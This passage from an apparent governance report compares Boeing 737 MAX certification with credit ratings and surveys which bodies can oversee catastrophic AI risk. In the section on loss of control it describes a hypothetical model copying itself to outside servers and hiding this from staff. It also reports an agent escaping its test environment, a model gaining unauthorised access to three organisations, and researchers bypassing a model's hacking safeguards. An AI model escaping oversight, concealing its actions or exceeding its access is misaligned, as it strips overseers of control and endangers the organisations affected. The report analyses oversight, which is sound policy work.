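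At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly identified it to the FAA by name and called it new. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could have known about MCAS without knowing that it deserved attention.

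Information about MCAS was split between two certification plans, one covering the tail controls and the other the autopilot and flight computer. The FAA initially kept the right to approve the main safety assessment in each plan. It delegated approval of the first assessment to Boeing in December 2016. When it rejected a version of the second in January 2017 because it needed corrections, it also delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

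On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the MCAS software act at lower speeds and move the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

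Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the redesign and that FAA staff saw the expanded software in flight tests. But JATR found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents still did not describe the change. It also found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had reused parts of the assessment for the previous 737 without examining them closely enough.

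Boeing's analysis of how failures combine across the whole aircraft could have revealed the danger. For the angle sensors, however, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed what a single false reading could now do. Boeing also kept the analysis internal, although the European regulator had recommended including it in the certification documents.

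Boeing's safety case relied on the assumption that pilots would react correctly in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and had no specific obligation to do so. In December 2015, a Boeing employee representing the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that such concerns did not reach the FAA. Boeing's procedures told employees representing the FAA to try to settle problems internally first, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

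The FAA also divided the work between its engineers, who assessed the design, and a separate group that decided what training pilots needed. Both received information about MCAS in fragments. FAA staff can flag an unusual feature in an "issue paper", which leads to closer examination. They produced 88 of these papers for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

### Two crashes and a compliant aircraft

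On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The same aircraft had the same problem the day before the Lion Air crash. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. But the captain's log entry did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not learn of the fix.

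After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of how MCAS had passed certification, in which it acknowledged gaps in the information from Boeing but identified no breach of the rules. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as evidence that the system was fundamentally flawed. The case also shows an accountability gap, since a forum that asks only whether everyone followed the rules would have found nobody at fault.

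Overlap between national regulators helped after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. But all three had earlier accepted the aircraft into service, so their independence was limited.

JATR believed that MCAS would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more involved in certifying it. The panel's findings deserve weight because it included foreign regulators and had access to Boeing's documents, although the FAA commissioned the review and chose its scope. But the FAA itself approved removing MCAS from the manual, and its managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on two other safety questions, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Taking delegated work back from Boeing would not have helped much if FAA managers were unwilling to act on what their staff found.

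### Taking the work back, and returning it

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who represent it and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check assumptions about how people will respond before delegating the assessment of a critical design feature. Checking those assumptions was one of the weakest points in the MCAS review. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an expert panel's separate evaluation of the redesigned software.

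The next serious failure was a production error. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 16,000 feet. All 177 people on board survived, and eight had minor injuries. Investigators found four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing (CBS News). The NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing workers had opened the panel during production without recording it, so no inspector checked that they had closed it properly. The agency blamed Boeing's training and supervision. According to the magazine Airways, it also found the FAA ineffective at making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with its procedure for removing parts.

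This accident suggests that ending delegation would not be enough on its own. The FAA certifies each design and also requires a final safety check and a certificate for every aircraft that leaves the factory. It took over the final check and certification of the MAX from Boeing in 2019, so government inspectors were responsible for clearing the aircraft with the missing bolts. A final inspection may be too late to find a fault behind a cabin wall, whoever carries it out.

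The FAA has since returned the task to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns issuing the certificates for the MAX and the larger 787. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them all itself because the company and the government inspectors had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

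Having Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors take turns was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's were more lenient, much like the alternating examinations that revealed how lenient some state bank supervisors were. But the test cannot detect faults that both groups overlook, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the results. It also does not show whether Boeing should assess new designs, which is where the review of MCAS failed. The FAA continues to certify new designs, including the MAX 10 in October 2026, an approval that triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

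### The defence from aviation's safety record

Delegation has a strong safety record in aviation. Regulators around the world use it, and JATR put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at one per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Manufacturers did most of the certification work for part of that period, and in 2018 four of them approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. JATR concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved.

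This safety record shows that a company can sometimes be trusted to assess its own products. It is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. Most flights also use designs that have been in service for years, so a badly certified new model hardly affects the overall record at first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

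Airlines operate millions of flights a year, and independent investigators examine the accidents, so certification errors tend to be found. A mistake in rating mortgage securities could stay hidden for years while house prices rose, then become visible in thousands of securities at once.

### When reliance on private assessors fails

| | Credit ratings | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the assessor? | The issuer of the security | Boeing, their employer |
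| Could the regulator check the work? | Capital rules accepted ratings without a second analysis | Yes in principle, but it had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's aircraft |
| Who was liable? | The agencies, mostly through settlements years later | Boeing, with the government largely protected |
| Did anyone examine the whole? | Nobody adequately tested what one housing slump would do to all the securities | Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function |

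Assessors paid by the companies they assess have a conflict of interest, but this alone cannot explain the failures, because issuers had paid for ratings since around 1970 and manufacturers had paid the FAA's representatives for even longer. The conflict becomes more dangerous when the regulator can no longer tell good work from bad. This can happen gradually as the regulator delegates difficult work and its own staff get less chance to learn it. Thoroughly checking a sample would preserve some of that skill and give assessors a reason to be careful, even if the regulator never had enough people to check everything.

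Liability came late and was uneven. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee whom prosecutors charged. The government is much harder to sue. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that accident victims could not claim damages from it over the FAA's decision to check manufacturers' work only selectively. This limit is reasonable, because courts would otherwise decide how regulators spend their budgets. But it leaves Congress as almost the only body that can hold the FAA to account for delegating too much.

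Large penalties might not have exposed either danger in time. A Boeing engineer who examined only the tail controls could do careful, honest work and still miss how a faulty sensor would affect a pilot. A rating analyst could judge one pool of mortgages reasonably well without seeing how many other securities depended on the same house prices. When a regulator divides an assessment into parts, someone needs to be responsible for examining how the parts interact and have access to all of them.

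Both systems also failed when they had to assess something new. The rating agencies had long experience with ordinary corporate bonds before they rated trillions of dollars of mortgage securities, and Boeing's engineers had certified many aircraft before they put MCAS on an airliner. Regulators trusted these assessors with unfamiliar products because of their record on familiar ones, but that record was a poor guide to their accuracy there. Auditors hired by AI companies have the same problem with almost every frontier model, and their record is much shorter.

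## Laws and charters: which bodies cover catastrophic AI risk

Laws and charters are the first factor in whether anyone has to check an AI company's safety work, or can stop the company if that work is poor. Hundreds of these documents now exist, and researchers have started sorting them by the dangers they cover.

### What the documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate more than 1,000 laws, standards and policy documents, most of them American, against a list of 24 AI risks. It found that security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency came up most often, while the danger from interacting AI systems was among the least covered.

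In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They separated documents that only mention a risk from those that set out specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
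| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |

The danger in the water-plant case belongs in the last row because it came from copies of a model working together. Hung and colleagues also describe cybersecurity documents that call for departments to coordinate but don't assign responsibilities to any of them. Such documents create leaderless overlap in writing, and Hung and colleagues suggest that the parties may then shift responsibility among themselves.

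The counts include bills that never became law, and they leave out classified documents and general laws that also apply to AI. A ban on biological weapons, for example, applies whether or not the maker used a chatbot. The language model is another source of error, since the researchers had compared its ratings with those of human reviewers on only six documents. Some of the errors they noticed overstated a document's coverage, so that bias probably doesn't explain the low counts. A bigger problem is that the counts don't show whether any body is responsible for a risk, which depends more on whether a law sets a clear duty and grants real powers than on how many documents cover the risk.

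The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination between agencies. Only about a fifth had such arrangements for controlling the deployment of risky systems, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents or for defining who is responsible for what. One would expect this pattern if hollow mandates were common. However, the ratings rest on the writers' judgement of published material, and the study leaves out military AI.

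### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with each of the 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

The experts estimated, on average, that without new safeguards there was about a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities, and the same chance from weapons and cyberattacks. The study's definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion even if nobody died, which is much looser than mass death or lasting damage to a society. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

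The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor on a five-point scale. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, as did "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public were among the most exposed to harm but mostly scored 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power and data also scored comparatively low.

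Saeri and colleagues think that sharing responsibility could add layers of protection, much as Landau argued. But they warn that "responsibility shared across many actors becomes responsibility held by none". The two groups that the experts held most responsible could also weaken together, because competition penalises careful developers and tempts them to lobby governments for weaker rules. That would be a common-mode failure, as described earlier. The warning draws on other research, and the experts' ratings do not test it.

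The survey's categories also don't show which specific body is responsible. Two experts could agree that governance actors are primarily responsible for AI-assisted weapons while one is thinking of a national regulator and the other of a standards committee. The study combined obligation, ability and causal influence into a single responsibility score, so the score can't be used to identify a body that has the duty to act but lacks the power.

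### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in giving one body authority over catastrophic AI risk. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

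The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps:

1. The office can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

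The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scientists' alert is useful because it lets people outside the office prompt an investigation, although the office can still decide not to open one.

So far the office has publicly used mainly the first step, requesting information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models. The questions covered security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit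 Modell-Rückruf*).

The office could still have too few staff to carry out this mandate. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small, and cited a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. An office with too few testers might also rely on the companies' own test results, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and national authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems. Many of the national authorities' most important duties have not started. According to the European Commission, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include AI that helps run a water supply, but the rules cover the safety of that system,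 not the model an attacker might use against it. The delay therefore has little effect on most catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The European standards committees have no duty to prevent a catastrophe and no power over any company, but they can affect when other bodies' duties begin. Christoph explains that when the Commission proposed the delay, it made the timing depend partly on whether technical standards were ready.

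### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more experience of testing frontier models than the AI Office. It has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference, and the government committed £100 million to it for its first two years. But it tests models by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. The government had pledged to regulate AI, but Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that it concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

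Under voluntary access, a company may be more open with testers because they cannot punish it, but it also decides which models the institute sees and when. If the institute found a serious danger and the company refused to act, ministers would have to look for a suitable power in another law.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has much stronger powers, but mostly over services that the public uses. The World Internet Conference lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labelling of AI-generated content, and chatbots that imitate people. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and let the authorities suspend a service. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A separate national framework discusses loss of control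 and weapons, but it is not binding.

### International bodies

None of the main international AI bodies can inspect a model without permission or stop its release. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report, governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The organization's purposes include safe AI development. Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override governments and that seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements.

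The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of AI testing institutes whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU. It runs joint tests and has published points of agreement on automated evaluation. The network has no powers, but its membership could still make it useful. For example, if the British institute found a dangerous capability and shared the result, the EU's AI Office could use it as grounds for its own investigation.

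The OECD runs a voluntary scheme in which companies report how they follow the G7 countries' code of conduct for advanced AI. It also counts AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. According to the World Internet Conference, this count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The count cannot include near misses that companies keep to themselves, which may be the most informative warnings of a catastrophe.

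The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for managing AI, and auditors can certify that a company follows some of them. The standards describe how to organise risk management but do not specify which models are too dangerous to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes advice on sharing information and responding to incidents.

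| Body | Duty on catastrophic risk | Access to models | Power to order a halt | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervise how providers of the most advanced models manage it | Compulsory | Yes, for models on the EU market | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and EU courts |
| EU national authorities | Indirect, through rules on AI systems | Compulsory for systems they supervise, once the rules apply | Yes, for those systems | National governments and courts |
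| European standards committees | None | None | None | Member standards organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test and advise | Voluntary | None | The technology secretary, who answers to Parliament |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly the security and content of public services | Compulsory for many public services | Yes, for public services | China's party and state leadership |
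| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Assess evidence; discuss policy | None | None | UN member states |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Compare methods and test jointly | Through its members | None | Each member's own government |
| OECD, including the G7 scheme | Collect reports | None | None | Member governments |
| ISO | None | None | None | National standards bodies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Share safety practices | None of its own | None | Member companies |
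| US federal and state bodies | Divided among many bodies | Mostly voluntary | Indirect and disputed | The president, Congress, state governments and courts |

Outside the United States, the EU's AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China have the strongest powers over models. Those powers depend largely on a company offering something to the public, so gaps are most likely before a model is released and after other people have their own copies of it.

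### Loss of control inside a company

Suppose a company trains a model that it uses only for its own programming and research. The model starts copying itself to outside servers and hiding this from the staff.

The Chinese rules on generative AI would not apply, and the British institute would have no right to know that the model existed. Governance documents generally cover this stage less. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they mention risks most often when discussing the deployment and operation of AI.

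Whether the AI Office could act is disputed. A company could point out that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that its preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The AI Office could respond that the preamble also says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and that the Act requires their providers to address risks that stem from development.

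The reach of the EU AI Act became a practical question in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Euronews report asks whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests show that the AI Office is willing to treat such incidents as its responsibility, but a court may eventually have to decide whether it has the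 authority to do so.

Even if the Act applies, withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the company never sold it. The AI Office would have to order the company to reduce the risk and threaten a fine, perhaps after the model had already spread.

Someone would also have to detect a loss of control. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts on security, investigations and AI, and found that no single institution combines network data, financial records and public sources to watch for one. They want a new body to do this, so they have some reason to emphasise the gap, but none of the bodies in the table has this task either. They suggest that a few large cloud providers may be in the best position to detect a runaway agent, because advanced agents mostly depend on these providers' computers. The Delphi panel gave infrastructure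 companies, including these providers, comparatively little responsibility.

The AI Office may therefore be responsible for this risk in the EU, if its powers extend that far. Outside the EU and the United States, none of the bodies described here has a clear duty to act, which leaves the company to supervise itself.

### Help with a biological weapon from a downloadable model

Suppose a company publishes a capable model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. Someone then removes its safeguards and uses it to plan a biological weapon.

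In the EU, the AI Act covers this risk before a model is published. Providers that distribute a model for free are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from its duties on systemic risk. They must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the AI Office can evaluate the model and restrict its release. But these duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation. A smaller model built only for biology could fall outside them.

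After a model is published, the AI Office can order a recall but cannot delete copies from private computers. Someone who removes the model's safeguards would probably not count as a new provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards usually takes far less. Even if they did count as a provider, someone planning a biological attack would be unlikely to comply with the Act.

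Other bodies could still interrupt the plot. Police might discover the plan, a company that makes DNA to order might refuse a suspicious request, and health agencies might detect an outbreak early. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, but it has no inspectors. These defences do not depend on where the attacker got the knowledge, so they provide the kind of overlap Landau recommended.

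The weakness is in the connections between the mandates described here. A testing institute might learn that a model can help with one difficult step in making a pathogen, but none of these mandates requires it to warn the companies that sell DNA. This is another case of overlap in which no body leads. Fewer than 30% of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

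Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, action by users and companies further down the supply chain would be too late or too small. If they are right, the decision to publish a model matters more than anything a regulator can do afterwards. In the EU, the AI Office can intervene in that decision. A developer elsewhere may be able to publish the same model without asking anyone for permission, and people in the EU could still download it.

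## The United States in 2025 and 2026: who can stop a frontier model

Most of the companies that train the strongest models are American, so the US government is better placed than any other to stop a model. In June 2026 it made Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw two of them within hours. Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, and the government did not publish its order.

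### The testers

The main civilian testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to reflect President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre.

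The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften its findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement also makes it harder to know whom to question. If a warning disappeared, the Commerce secretary could blame the White House, which has no formal responsibility for the centre.

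The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency with far greater resources, has also taken a leading role in testing models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

### A voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework, in consultation with the Commerce Department and two White House offices. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other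 trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

The order does not explain what happens if a model does badly. It also rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or says when the public may use a covered model. On paper, the agencies could examine a dangerous model if its developer agreed, but the order gave them no power to stop it.

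The mandate was also narrow, because the order's definition of a covered model excluded a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order did create a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share software flaws and coordinate repairs. In the water-plant case, such a clearinghouse might have noticed the series of flaws in pump controllers, but someone would still have had to report that a model had found them.

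### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. It gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

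*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this finding reached the government partly by chance. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Anthropic's hacking-capable models. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites an unnamed source for another account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

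The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, told Anthropic to expect export controls. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

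Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and that agency heads gradually approved later ones. Some partners regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

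This is strong evidence against the claim that fragmented governance leaves nobody able to act. At least five federal bodies took part, and with that many involved, Buzbee and Diekmann would expect each to wait for the others. Yet only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the withdrawal. The president could decide which agency acted, and the Commerce Department had a legal tool that could take effect immediately. The government was also already alert to the danger, since the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post.

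It is less clear whether the government would treat every company this way. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company was challenging in court. But the government also slowed OpenAI, which was on much better terms with it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received clearance for a broad launch in July.

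### Authority, evidence and appeal

The legal authority for the Anthropic order is disputed. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as chips that might end up in Chinese weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from all countries. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies, which seems a better fit. Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible but the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, while a lawyer quoted by Herrera and Nolan thought the order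 was on "very shaky legal ground".

The evidence is also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but a group of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, according to Fortune (2026). Officials replied that the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. They may have been less worried about these flaws than about what else a user could get from a powerful model by bypassing its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a much broader one exists.

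The accounts even differ on what the government's testers thought. The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate, whereas Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both could be true if the researchers thought the safeguards were strong but still wanted this hole closed. Outsiders cannot check, because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

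Officials explained the decision mainly through anonymous briefings and a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had no earlier warning and only 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger and the government had provided only verbal evidence.

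Anthropic had little chance of a quick appeal. The export-control law, as published on the government site govinfo, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. That made it hard to argue, as MetLife had, that the agency had departed from its own guidance, and the Commerce Department had published no guidance on dangerous models anyway. Anthropic could probably still have argued in court that the order violated free speech or exceeded the law, but negotiating was likely to be faster. Customers and foreign governments that had lost access had even fewer options.

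OpenAI had even less to challenge in court, because it had agreed to a request and received no order. It agreed just after seeing what happened to Anthropic, although RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

| Step | Who decided, and with what authority | Evidence the government published | Who explained it | Who could appeal |
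|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework, 2 June | The president, by executive order | None; the test of models is classified | The White House, in the order | Nobody, since the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Export controls, 12 June | The Commerce secretary, under a disputed reading of export law | None | Anthropic, Sacks and unnamed officials | Anthropic, but without the usual judicial review |
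| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | OpenAI | Nobody, since there was no order |
| End of the controls, 30 June | The Commerce secretary, after several agencies agreed | None | Anthropic, and a letter that reporters saw | Nobody had an obvious route |

The episode closely resembles the earlier hypothetical in which a cyber agency orders a company to withdraw a model overnight without giving reasons. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, the government disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users over a minor flaw, but if the government was right, it may have prevented serious attacks. The public record contains too little information to determine who was right, so it also offers little guidance on when the government should intervene this way again.

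Export controls are also an unreliable way to stop a model. They worked here because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving the model to American citizens, some of whom might have misused it. A ban on foreign users would not contain a model that was trying to escape from a company's own computers.

### The defence of flexible rules

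The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not make it public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

That month Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to settle the administration's AI policy. Its members disagree on basic questions. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes wider divisions in the administration, where Bessent and the White House chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. The task force could give AI policy a clear leader, but its co-chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that it may divide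 regulation among several agencies, which could create more overlap with no one in charge.

Kupor defends the absence of fixed rules by arguing that AI changes too fast. He thinks the worst thing the government could do is assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulation on it. Leading developers promised outside audits in a White House accord in September. Kupor and other officials also expect these audits, along with reports made directly to company boards, to discipline companies through securities law. However, securities law mainly protects investors, and most victims of a catastrophe would not own shares in the company responsible.

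The argument about speed is persuasive for technical thresholds, because a law that named a particular hacking test in 2024 would have been nearly useless by 2026. The argument is much weaker for procedure. A law could require the agency to give written reasons, let the company respond within a few days and report to Congress, and these requirements would not become obsolete when a stronger model appeared. The agency could keep updating its tests, even secret ones, but would still have to show a judge or a congressional committee why a model had failed them.

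Critics on the left and right emphasise these missing procedures. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president who can approve models in secret could give a political ally early access or hold back a favoured company's rival. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

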